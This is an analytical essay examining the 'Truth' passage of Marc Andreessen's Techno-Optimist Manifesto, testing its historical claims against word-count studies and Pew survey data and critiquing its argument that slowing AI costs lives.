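# Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and its claim that technology is "the glory of human ambition"

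## What the passage says and where it stands in the manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He published it on 16 October 2023 in his Substack newsletter and on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm he co-founded. Techno-optimism usually means the view that technology brings, or can bring, far more good than harm. Andreessen's version adds that free markets should drive technology and that slowing it down is wrong.

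Near the beginning, under the heading "Truth", Andreessen calls technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement". He adds that people rightly glorified it for centuries and stopped only recently. The passage is ten sentences and ninety words long. It contains very little argument, but much of the rest of the manifesto depends on it, because it presents technology as a good thing that somebody has slandered.

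### The author, his money and his earlier essays

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, which Shin (2023) describes as the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he started the investment firm a16z with Ben Horowitz. By the time he wrote the manifesto, the firm had invested in well-known AI companies. In March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023). A month later it reportedly joined other investors in buying more than $300 million of shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dixit (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI completes $300 million funding*, gave the valuation as $27 billion to $29 billion. The firm's financial interest in AI has grown since then. Reuters reported in January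 2026 that a16z had raised more than $15 billion, its largest sum ever, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure.

Andreessen's investments give him a financial interest in arguing that nobody should slow AI down. That doesn't make him wrong, but he has judged his opponents harshly for similar interests. In June 2023 he wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a "Bootlegger", his word for people who profit from the rules they campaign for. Readers who accept that reasoning have the same grounds to suspect Andreessen's motives.

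Two of his earlier essays are relevant to the passage. In *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen (2020) asked why rich Western countries could not produce enough cotton swabs, masks and ventilators in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. He blamed a lack of desire and will, along with inertia and regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules in their own favor. He ruled out money, capitalism and technical skill as causes. He wrote that the fault was "ours", on the political left and right alike, because we chose not to build.

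In his second essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic and said that concern about "AI risk" had developed into a cult. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he felt he could not let it continue.

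Andreessen was reacting to a debate about AI safety, which is the use of research, testing or regulation to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The debate had become very public that spring. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the plainest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The statement's signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Some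 of the people Andreessen was arguing with ran companies his firm had reportedly just bought into.

Governments then took up the subject. A UK Government press release of August 2023, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, announced that the first global summit on AI safety would be held on 1 and 2 November. Andreessen published his manifesto about two weeks before the summit.

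### The form of the manifesto

Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 15 parts and 113 uses of the phrase "We believe" in the manifesto, and compared its frequent line breaks to those of a poem. Andreessen doesn't use the phrase in the first two parts, "Lies" and "Truth", where he states his claims as fact.

The next six parts present Andreessen's economic case. They cover growth, markets, the "techno-capital machine", intelligence, energy and abundance. "Techno-capital machine" is a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land for technology and markets feeding each other's growth. In these parts he also endorses accelerationism, by which he means deliberately speeding up technological development. Four parts on temperament, values and the good life follow, then "The Enemy", where he says whom or what he opposes, and a short part on the future.

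The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", which Andreessen offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". It includes Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, but also Andy Warhol, three social media accounts and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Several are serious scholars of technology and growth, such as the economic historian Joel Mokyr. But Andreessen does not connect any of them to the history he asserts in "Truth", so a reader who wanted to check it would have to guess which book to consult.

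A Progress Forum post, also titled *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reproduces the whole "Truth" section as its sample of the text. One commenter there thought that complaints about missing sources and nuance misunderstood what Andreessen was doing. The commenter has a point, since readers don't expect footnotes in a call to arms. But this defense works better for the manifesto's exhortations than for its history, and Andreessen invites readers to check his claims by using "Lies" and "Truth" as headings.

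### "Lies"

"Truth" is a reply to the section before it, "Lies", and makes little sense without it. "Lies" opens with "We are being lied to." Five sentences then begin with "We are told". The first lists ten charges against technology, including that it takes jobs, lowers wages, increases inequality, threatens health, ruins the environment, corrupts children and is always about to ruin everything. The other four describe attitudes we are supposedly told to adopt, such as anger, pessimism and misery about the future. A line among them mentions Prometheus, who in Greek myth gave fire to humanity and suffered endless torture for it. Andreessen names Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator as modern versions of the myth and says that it "haunts our nightmares".

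Andreessen writes "We are told" without identifying who is doing the telling until "The Enemy", twelve parts later. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) answered the line about anger and resentment with "Are we?" and treated it as a straw man. Meyer conceded that a few people take a wholly negative view of AI in particular, and gave the example of Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal.

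People do make these charges, but Andreessen doesn't support calling them "lies". A liar has to know that what he says is false, and Andreessen offers no evidence that anyone does. Four of his five examples are instructions, like the one to be pessimistic, and instructions can't be lies because they are neither true nor false. Later, in "The Meaning of Life", he calls the complaint that machines remove choice from our lives "undoubtedly true", but argues that material abundance more than makes up for it.

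In "Truth", Andreessen turns from what technology does to how we ought to feel about it. He doesn't rebut the charges in "Lies" there, though the two headings suggest he will. He addresses jobs and wages later, in "Markets", and the environment in "Energy", but he never returns to the charge about children.

### "Truth", line by line

The first two sentences differ by one word: civilization "was built on technology" and "is built on technology". Andreessen had used nearly the same line at the end of *It's Time to Build*, but there the foundation was "production" and "building". That 2020 essay was as much about houses, schools and surgical masks as about electronics, while "technology" is what a16z invests in.

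In the famous third sentence, Andreessen describes technology as "the glory of human ambition and achievement". He also calls it "the spearhead of progress" and says that people fulfill their potential through it. Shortening the first description to "the glory of human ambition" leaves out its praise for what people have accomplished and keeps only its praise for what they want to accomplish. The artist Ben Grosser deliberately cut much more of the text. His redacted version, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen and Grosser, 2023), leaves nothing under "Lies" and only "Technology is the glory" and "be Techno-Optimists" under "Truth".

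The fourth sentence makes a claim about history: "For hundreds of years, we properly glorified this – until recently." It describes a golden age and a fall but gives no date, place or example. The word "this" is also a little unclear, since it could mean technology or the ambition and achievement behind it.

Andreessen then writes, "I am here to bring the good news." It is the only sentence of his own in the manifesto that uses "I", and the language is religious, since "gospel" comes from the Old English for "good news". The critical newsletter Disconnect also noticed the religious tone and wrote of "the prophets of techno-optimism". Andreessen had already used the sentence near the top of his June essay, where the good news was that AI would not destroy the world. In the manifesto, four months later, the good news is about technology as a whole.

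Andreessen's news is that we can reach "a far superior way of living, and of being". The words "and of being" promise much more than cheap goods, which fits poorly with his later insistence that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy". He also says that we have the tools, the systems, the ideas and "the will". In 2020 he said will was what we lacked. He doesn't explain the change, but his 2021 essay *Technology Saves the World* may. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, quotes from the essay, in which Andreessen said he was proud of how the industry had answered his call to build during the pandemic. The meaning of "we" has probably changed too. In 2020 it meant Western society, and by 2023 it looks more like the people who already agree with him.

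In the last two sentences, Andreessen calls on readers to join, saying it is time, "once again", to raise the technology flag and to be techno-optimists. The phrase "once again" makes sense only if the golden age happened.

The passage's ten sentences do not mention AI. The closest earlier reference is to the Terminator, in "Lies", and Andreessen first discusses AI by name in the sixth part, "Intelligence". He would surely apply the praise to AI, which he had called "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing" our civilization has created. Still, quoting the "glory" line as a statement about AI adds a claim that the passage does not make.

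### Three assertions

Without the rhetoric, the passage comes down to three assertions:

1. Civilization rests on technology.
2. For hundreds of years people glorified technology, and they were right to.
3. Recently they stopped.

The first is a factual claim, and a safe one because it is so broad. In the part that follows, Andreessen defines technology as "new knowledge, new tools", which includes farming, writing and sewers, and it is hard to imagine a civilization without any of that. The claim would hold even if civilization also rested on other things, such as law. And because it isn't about any particular invention, someone can accept it and still want to keep a given machine off the market.

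The "glory" sentence is a value judgment that Andreessen states right beside this fact, in the same tone. Someone who thinks the glory of human achievement is music, or the abolition of slavery, has made no factual mistake. Andreessen later equates progress with growth and calls technology the only perpetual source of growth. "The spearhead of progress" is therefore praise unless you accept that equation, which makes it an economic claim that evidence could support or undermine.

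The word "properly" makes the second assertion two claims, that people glorified technology and that they were right to do so. The first is a question for historians, but evidence that people praised technology would not settle the second, since people have glorified many things for centuries that they should not have.

The third claim is also factual, but too vague to test. Andreessen doesn't say who "we" are, or when "recently" was. The best clue is in "The Enemy", where he describes a six-decade campaign against technology, which would put the turn in the early 1960s. But in his June essay, he wrote that each important new technology in history has set off a moral panic, and his examples included electric lighting, cars and radio. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a society can celebrate a technology and panic over it in the same decade. But the golden age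 is harder to locate if all three of these technologies set off panics in the middle of it.

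## Whether technology was glorified for centuries and is now maligned

The manifesto's "six decades" put the turn against technology in the early 1960s. Andreessen was more specific soon after publishing it, when the sympathetic writer James Pethokoukis interviewed him for *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He placed the age of confidence in the First Industrial Revolution and "particularly" the Second, which he dated from 1880 to 1940. He said the old attitude lasted until "probably 1960", when a "suppressive cultural blanket" began to come down.

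Andreessen was more candid with Pethokoukis than in the manifesto. He said there were "huge fights along the way" and traced the hostility to progress back "100, 120, 140 years", to communism and to Fabianism, the British movement for gradual socialism. Those dates, 1923, 1903 and 1883, all fall inside his golden age. So the claim worth testing is that the balance between praise and attack shifted in the 1960s.

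### Praise for machines

People did celebrate machines. The Great Exhibition of 1851 in London drew about six million visits to a glass hall full of engines, looms and manufactured goods. The historian David Nye argued in *American Technological Sublime* (1994) that railways, bridges and skyscrapers came to inspire in Americans the awe that earlier writers had reserved for mountains and waterfalls. This is good evidence for Andreessen's claim because it concerns the general public as well as engineers and investors.

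But this awe doesn't fit Andreessen's story perfectly. It includes fear, and Edmund Burke, who wrote the classic 18th-century account of the sublime, based the sublime on terror. Nye also follows this awe up to the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969, which drew enormous crowds about six years after the turn against technology.

The manifesto contains an example of the old attitude. Andreessen quotes Thomas Murray, a US atomic energy commissioner, who in 1953 called the splitting atom "a God-given instrument to do the constructive work of mankind". Just before that, though, he praises Richard Nixon for proposing a thousand nuclear power plants in 1973, so a president still had ambitions on that scale ten years into the supposed demoralization.

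Andreessen says people "properly" glorified technology, but the fact that they glorified it doesn't show they were right to. The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, one of Andreessen's "patron saints," declared in a 1909 manifesto that a racing car was more beautiful than a famous Greek statue. In the same text, he glorified war as the world's only hygiene.

### Counting the language of progress

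Examples are easy to find on either side, so some researchers have counted words instead. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They were testing the theory that a belief in using science to improve human life helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. The theory comes from Joel Mokyr, whom Andreessen lists among his "patron saints".

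An earlier draft (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2023), which used 173,031 works, explains the method. The researchers counted how often each word appeared in a volume, ignoring word order. A statistical model then grouped words that tend to occur together into 60 topics, which the researchers used to measure how much of each volume was about science, religion or political economy. A volume's progress score was the share of its words that came from a list of seven: progress, advance, improvement, rise, stride, amelioration and betterment. They scored industrial language in a similar way, using words from the indexes of five machinery handbooks.

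Books that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Books with more industrial language did so from the 18th century on, according to the published version (the draft's summary said the 17th). If this orientation lasted until 1960, it lasted roughly two centuries, just about long enough to count as "hundreds of years".

The claim that technology was "glorified" is harder to support. Works of pure science stayed roughly neutral in the draft's results. Almelhem and colleagues repeated the count with words such as "hopeful", "cheerful" and "sanguine", and found that books combining science and political economy had not become more optimistic, even though they contained more writing about improvement.

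The method has other limits. Few books survive from the early period, and the researchers say that their regressions do not show cause and effect. A word count can't distinguish praise of progress from a complaint about it, and "rise" in a book on political economy may refer to the price of bread. Above all, the collection stops in 1900, sixty years before the change that Andreessen describes.

John Burn-Murdoch extended the analysis to the present in a *Financial Times* column, *Is the west talking itself into decline?*, which the site Today in the Markets reposted. He used Google Ngram, which tracks how often words appear in millions of scanned books. He found that terms for progress, improvement and the future have become about 25 percent less frequent since the 1960s, while terms for threats, risks and worries have become several times more common. This is the best evidence for Andreessen's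 date, and Burn-Murdoch wasn't trying to defend that date.

I would still be wrong to treat it as a measure of what people think about machines.

Google's collection counts every book equally, however few people read it, and scientific texts make up a growing part of it after 1900, as *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) points out. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) reports "strong limits" on what the collection can reveal about social and cultural change. In *How not to do things with words* (2012), the literary scholar Ted Underwood adds that nobody knows the collection's mix of genres. An apparent decline in moral vocabulary might only mean that publishers were printing fewer conduct books. Similarly, more books on epidemiology and finance would increase talk of risk, even if nobody had changed their mind about technology.

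The date is also open to dispute. An essay in the pro-progress newsletter Roots of Progress dates the loss of faith to the World Wars and calls the change in sentiment after the first one "stark". On this account, poison gas and bombing were enough to make people lose faith, without any campaign. One commenter objected that Western growth was unusually strong between 1947 and 1973, which is hard to reconcile with the view that progress depends on believing in it.

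### Fear in the same centuries

Opposition to machines is at least as old as the exhibitions. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines they blamed for low wages and poor work, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites are weaker evidence of technophobia than their reputation suggests, because many of them worked with machines and objected to how employers were using them. But they clearly weren't glorifying technology, and if the manifesto's "we" means society, it has to include them.

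Writers complained too. William Blake wrote of "dark Satanic Mills" in the first decade of the 19th century, and in 1829 Thomas Carlyle lamented that people had grown mechanical "in head and in heart". William Wordsworth wrote a sonnet in 1833 accepting steamboats and railways, but another in 1844 protesting against a railway into the Lake District. Suspicion came from the right as well as the left. Philip Ball, in *The death of progress*, describes a conservative tradition, rooted in Burke, that distrusts progress because it sees stability and custom as the source of what is good in society.

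One of the nightmares Andreessen names in "Lies" dates from the centuries when he says technology was glorified. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, with the subtitle *The Modern Prometheus*. Victor Frankenstein also uses the word "glory" when he imagines a cure for all disease: "what glory would attend the discovery". The creature turns violent only after its maker and everyone else have rejected it, so the novel can just as easily support the view that inventors should look after what they make as serve as a warning against invention.

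The Prometheus myth is much older than any industrial revolution. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that it haunts our nightmares, but he gave Pethokoukis a more balanced reading, in which fire keeps people warm and safe and also serves as a weapon. "Technologies are double-edged swords," he said. Many people who worry about technology would agree. Andreessen's third example, Oppenheimer, was a real physicist who directed the building of the atomic bomb, and a myth is hardly needed to explain why people fear nuclear weapons.

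The manifesto itself contains evidence against the golden age. In "The Techno-Capital Machine", Andreessen writes that the upward spiral has run for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". If the howling was continuous, it didn't begin in the 1960s. His list of patron saints includes the account of Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about new inventions, and Calestous Juma, whose *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers resistance to technologies from coffee to genetically modified crops. Their work helps Andreessen argue that past fears were overblown, but it gives little support to the claim that fear of technology is new.

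Andreessen could reply that most people admired technology while a vocal minority objected. That is coherent, and may well be true of some periods, but it reduces his claim that technology went from glorified to maligned to a claim that the share of critics grew, and he gives no figures for that.

### The charge of Whig history

The historian Adam Tooze criticized the manifesto more broadly on the podcast *Ones and Tooze* in November 2023, placing it in the tradition of Whig history. Such history presents the past as progress toward the present and tends to sort people into those who helped that progress and those who hindered it. Tooze pointed to the manifesto's opening quotation from Marian Tupy, which runs from 290,000 years of foraging to the sharp rise in living standards from the 18th century onward, and called the manifesto's outlook an American "faith-based view of history".

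The best reply is that living standards really did rise, and a historian can say so without thinking the rise was inevitable. Andreessen plainly thinks people can stop progress, or he wouldn't have needed to write a manifesto. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined". His story also includes sixty years of decline, which would be odd if he thought progress was inevitable.

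I think that reply answers

 the charge of inevitability but not the charge of sorting. "Luddites" appear in the manifesto only as people who howl, and a reader would never learn that they had a grievance about wages.

### Who maligns technology now

Pethokoukis asked Andreessen how the country could have turned against technology when Americans love their smartphones. Andreessen replied that there was "a lot of truth" in this, but said he was criticizing "our elite culture, not our mass culture", meaning the people who set policy and run the media. Citing the Edelman survey from memory, he said trust in big technology companies had fallen about two points, from 72 to 70. The manifesto refers to "our present society" without limiting its criticism to elite culture.

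Andreessen made two other concessions that imply the campaign against technology has lasted less than six decades. He said that his views had been "totally conventional" 30 years earlier, and that microchips and software had enjoyed a "free pass" for 40 or 50 years because people didn't find them threatening. The critical essay *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* makes a similar point by jokingly asking whether we have "decided it's 1993 again", a year that falls in the middle of the campaign by Andreessen's count.

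Public opinion about AI is much more hostile than the Edelman figures would suggest. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. Pew has asked the question since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first year:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
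|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and shortly before the manifesto. A campaign that began in the 1960s poorly explains an eight-month jump. Among adults under 30, the concern has kept growing, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The same survey found that 71 percent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

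Andreessen told Pethokoukis to look at what people do as well as what they say, and chatbot use has grown. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, when Pew worded the question differently. Thirty percent of adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said that they hurt it. Yet 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent thought that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent too slowly.

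These answers are consistent, because someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still fear losing their job to it. Use is therefore weak evidence of approval. But people can also be concerned about a technology without despising it, and more than a third of Pew's respondents were as excited as they were concerned.

These figures also don't measure attitudes to technology in general, because Pew's questions were about AI. They don't represent attitudes to AI worldwide either, since concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

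The evidence supports a fairly modest version of Andreessen's claim. Many people celebrated technology in the 19th and early 20th centuries, British writers on industry had linked it with improvement since the 18th, and books have probably given more space to risk since the 1960s. The evidence doesn't show that "we" all once glorified technology, or that people have generally turned against it since. Americans have become wary of AI in particular, but most of that change happened in 2023.

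## How praise of technology becomes a case against AI safety

Andreessen never sets out his argument in order, and because he begins so many lines with "We believe", it is hard to tell his premises from his conclusions. A fair reconstruction has seven steps:

1. Civilization rests on technology.
2. Technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and everything good comes from growth.
3. More technology can solve any material problem.
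4. Free markets steer technology well, and nearly all of the benefit goes to the public.
5. AI is a "universal problem solver".
6. Slowing AI therefore costs lives, and the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder".
7. Ideas that could slow it, such as "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", therefore belong to a "demoralization campaign".

The first step comes from "Truth" and is too broad to be worth disputing. The trouble starts with the claims about growth.

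### Growth and "more technology"

Andreessen says growth comes from population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Many economists would accept much of this. In 1957 Robert Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and the rest to extra capital such as machinery. He counted as technical change all the growth that extra capital didn't explain, including the effects of better schooling and management. His finding still supports the view that a country can't get richer forever by buying more of the same machines.

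The claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is harder to defend. Andreessen puts it right after a quotation from the economist Paul Collier, who says growth is "not a cure-all". O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that extra income does little for well-being once people have what they need, though other economists dispute this. Andreessen needs only the weaker claim that growth does a lot of good, because slowing it would then do real harm.

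Andreessen then says that technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. His examples include the Green Revolution, electric lighting and vaccines. He could have added the ozone layer, which is slowly healing now that chemists have found substitutes for the refrigerants that were destroying it. But governments had also agreed on a treaty to phase out the old chemicals.

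*Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* calls the claim "willful self-deception". Its author, Dave Karpf, points out that the techno-optimists of the 1990s also promised to fix the environment, and that the trends are still bad despite recent progress in clean energy. This doesn't refute Andreessen, because he gives no deadline and an unsolved problem may still be solvable. But without a deadline, no failure could count against him. Waiting for a solution also wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to find one.

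Andreessen's broad definition of technology also covers much AI safety work. A method for detecting when an AI system is deceiving its users would be new knowledge and a new tool, so he ought to want more such work.

### Markets and the 2 percent

Andreessen takes his case for markets from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together in a way no planner could. The planned economies of the 20th century are good evidence for this, but few people who want safety tests for AI want a planned economy.

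Andreessen also writes that a trade between a willing buyer and a willing seller happens only if both benefit. That leaves out everyone else, such as people who live downwind of a factory. And markets did not produce all of his examples. The Internet grew out of a US military research network, and Andreessen helped write the Mosaic web browser at a publicly funded computing center in Illinois.

His best evidence is a figure from the economist William Nordhaus. Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value and the other 98 percent goes to society, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure matches Nordhaus's estimate, described in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), that innovators in US businesses outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation after the Second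 World War.

He reached this result by combining two estimates. Innovators keep about 7 percent of the surplus in the first year, and that share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors copy their inventions. On an invention worth $100 a year to society, the innovator would make $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $1 in the tenth, while the public keeps benefiting.

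Nordhaus was measuring "Schumpeterian profits", which are profits above the normal return on investment and risk, so the 2 percent excludes a technology company's ordinary profits. The figure is also an average, and NBER notes that industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals, may keep far more. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and still found that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the gains. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is citing a finding that Nordhaus used to explain the dot-com bubble, in which investors greatly overestimated how much of the gains new companies could keep.

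Andreessen is right about who gets the gains, but Nordhaus's calculation leaves out a technology's damage to bystanders. His figure also makes it harder to believe that markets direct invention well. If inventors keep two cents of every dollar of benefit, profit is a poor guide to which inventions would help people most. Economists commonly treat that gap as a reason for governments to fund research. Nordhaus won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change and has long argued for a carbon tax, because prices alone don't include the damage.

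O'Neill and colleagues find blind faith in markets more worrying than blind faith in technology, and complain that accelerationists want an 18th-century economic system to manage 21st-century technology. The system's age is not evidence against it, since courts are even older. Their better argument is that competition rewards AI companies for speed and profit, which are not the same as safety.

### AI and "a form of murder"

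Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" and says it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. "Universal" is an exaggeration, but AI has become much more general since he wrote the manifesto. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten kinds of mental ability on which GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. But the more general AI becomes, the more certain it is that some people will try to use it for harm, such as making a virus deadlier.

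From this, Andreessen concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Many readers got the next line from 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, which doesn't report it quite accurately. The manifesto mentions regulation only in the phrase "regulatory capture". Andreessen uses "a form of murder" to describe deaths that an AI could have prevented if nobody had blocked its development.

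Andreessen's claim applies to anything that slows AI down. Regulation can do that, so the headline is understandable, but so can a company's decision to spend another month testing its own model. The claim doesn't apply to a rule that causes no delay.

The manifesto's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths has a serious point behind it, because caution does have victims and they are easy to overlook. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, everyone hears about it, but if it takes three extra years to approve a drug that works, the patients who die waiting may never know that it could have saved them.

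Murder, though, normally requires intent, and people who delay an AI because they think it might kill someone don't intend anyone's death. If good intentions are no excuse, then deaths caused by an AI that somebody rushed out would also be a form of murder, and Andreessen doesn't consider those deaths.

His recent views also make the harm from delay harder to estimate. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarizes his view that AI utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people. If hospitals will take years to adopt an AI anyway, inventing it a year later may lead to fewer deaths than the manifesto implies. Andreessen would probably blame the hospitals' rules for the slow adoption. In *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, he argued that many of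 the biggest barriers to progress come from regulation, policy and infrastructure.

### From technology in general to every technology at full speed

The main gap in the argument is that technology as a whole can have done far more good than harm even if some technologies did more harm than good. No amount of evidence about growth can fill that gap. Medicine has done great good, but around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, which Americans largely escaped because a regulator delayed its approval. Andreessen himself writes that "change only happens on the margin". Anyone deciding how fast to build AI is deciding about one technology, and the average record of all the others is weak evidence about it.

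Andreessen doesn't really treat all technology alike. He wants America and its allies to be technologically stronger than their "autocratic rivals", so he must think it matters who has a technology as well as how much of it there is.

Andreessen's best defense would be that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out badly. Western countries tried to judge nuclear power and, in his view, made perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. If people are that bad at choosing, "always go faster" might be a better rule than deciding case by case. That rule works well when people can recover from their mistakes, as engineers did when they studied plane crashes and built safer planes. People who worry about existential risk believe that humanity might not be able to recover from a mistake with advanced AI.

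Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, made the friendliest version of this objection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published six weeks after the manifesto, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful. His chart of life expectancy shows drops from wars, famines and the Spanish flu, but the overall rise is much larger than any of them.

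In "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin wrote that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some reduce the harm that others do. He thinks people have to choose these directions deliberately, because companies that maximize profit won't find them automatically. He also thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care.

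Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralization or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone too much control over them. He includes physical protection, defenses against disease, cybersecurity and ways to resist misinformation. He also includes blockchains, so he has a financial interest of his own.

The difficulty with d/acc is telling defense from attack. A program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, and the same virology research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. But Buterin's objection still works if people can identify even a few technologies as unusually protective or unusually dangerous, because then going full speed on everything is not the best policy.

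The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked a different assumption, that people will stay in control of AI. His *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* appeared on 13 June 2023, four months before the manifesto, and responded to an essay Andreessen had published that month. In that essay, Andreessen described AI as owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology", and said that it would not come alive any more than a toaster would.

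Patel called the idea that you will "completely control any system you build" obviously false, and thought a hacker like Andreessen should know better. Engineers can lose control of a machine they built even if it isn't alive and doesn't want anything, as happened in the Chernobyl meltdown.

In the manifesto, Andreessen predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to drive intelligence "to infinity", so he seems to have more in mind than tools that make people smarter. But in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), an interview with Joe Rogan, he still describes AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation". Patel's argument shows that nobody should take control for granted, but not how likely a catastrophe is, and humanity survived the Chernobyl disaster.

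### What a delay would have to achieve

Some simple arithmetic shows what Andreessen would need to know to call delay deadly. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs a certain number of lives but also reduces the chance of human extinction. About 8.2 billion people are alive. The delay breaks even when the reduction in risk, multiplied by 8.2 billion, equals the number of lives it costs. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from anyone's forecast:

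| Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0.012 percentage points (1 in 8,200) |
| 10 million | about 0.12 percentage points (1 in 820) |
| 62 million, or roughly everyone who dies in a year | about 0.76 percentage points (1 in 132) |

The last row assumes that AI would have prevented every death in the world for a year, and the threshold is still under one percentage point. Many experts think the total risk is much larger. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38 percent of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 10 percent or more. If they are right, a delay that leads to a million deaths only has to remove about one part in 800 of the risk to break even.

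That doesn't mean a delay would reduce the risk enough. It might achieve nothing if researchers didn't use the time to make AI safer. It might even increase the risk if careful companies stopped and careless ones caught up. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million should oppose the delay in every row of the table, because on that estimate there isn't enough risk to remove.

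The calculation also counts only people alive now. Andreessen hopes for 50 billion people or more, living on many planets. Anyone who shares that hope has more to lose from extinction, so a smaller cut in the risk would justify the same delay.

Andreessen doesn't estimate in the manifesto how many deaths a delay in AI would cause or how many it would prevent. Without those estimates, he can say that a delay might cause deaths, but not that it would cause more than it prevented.

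### The enemy ideas

In "The Enemy", Andreessen lists twelve names for the demoralization campaign. Four appear in the last step above. The other eight are "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the UN's "Sustainable Development Goals", "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism", the "Precautionary Principle", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth".

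Some of these ideas conflict with Andreessen's. Supporters of degrowth, for example, want rich countries to produce and consume less. But the Sustainable Development Goals include economic growth, industry, innovation and affordable energy, which is close to his program. Venture capital firms also practice risk management when they spread their money over dozens of start-ups.

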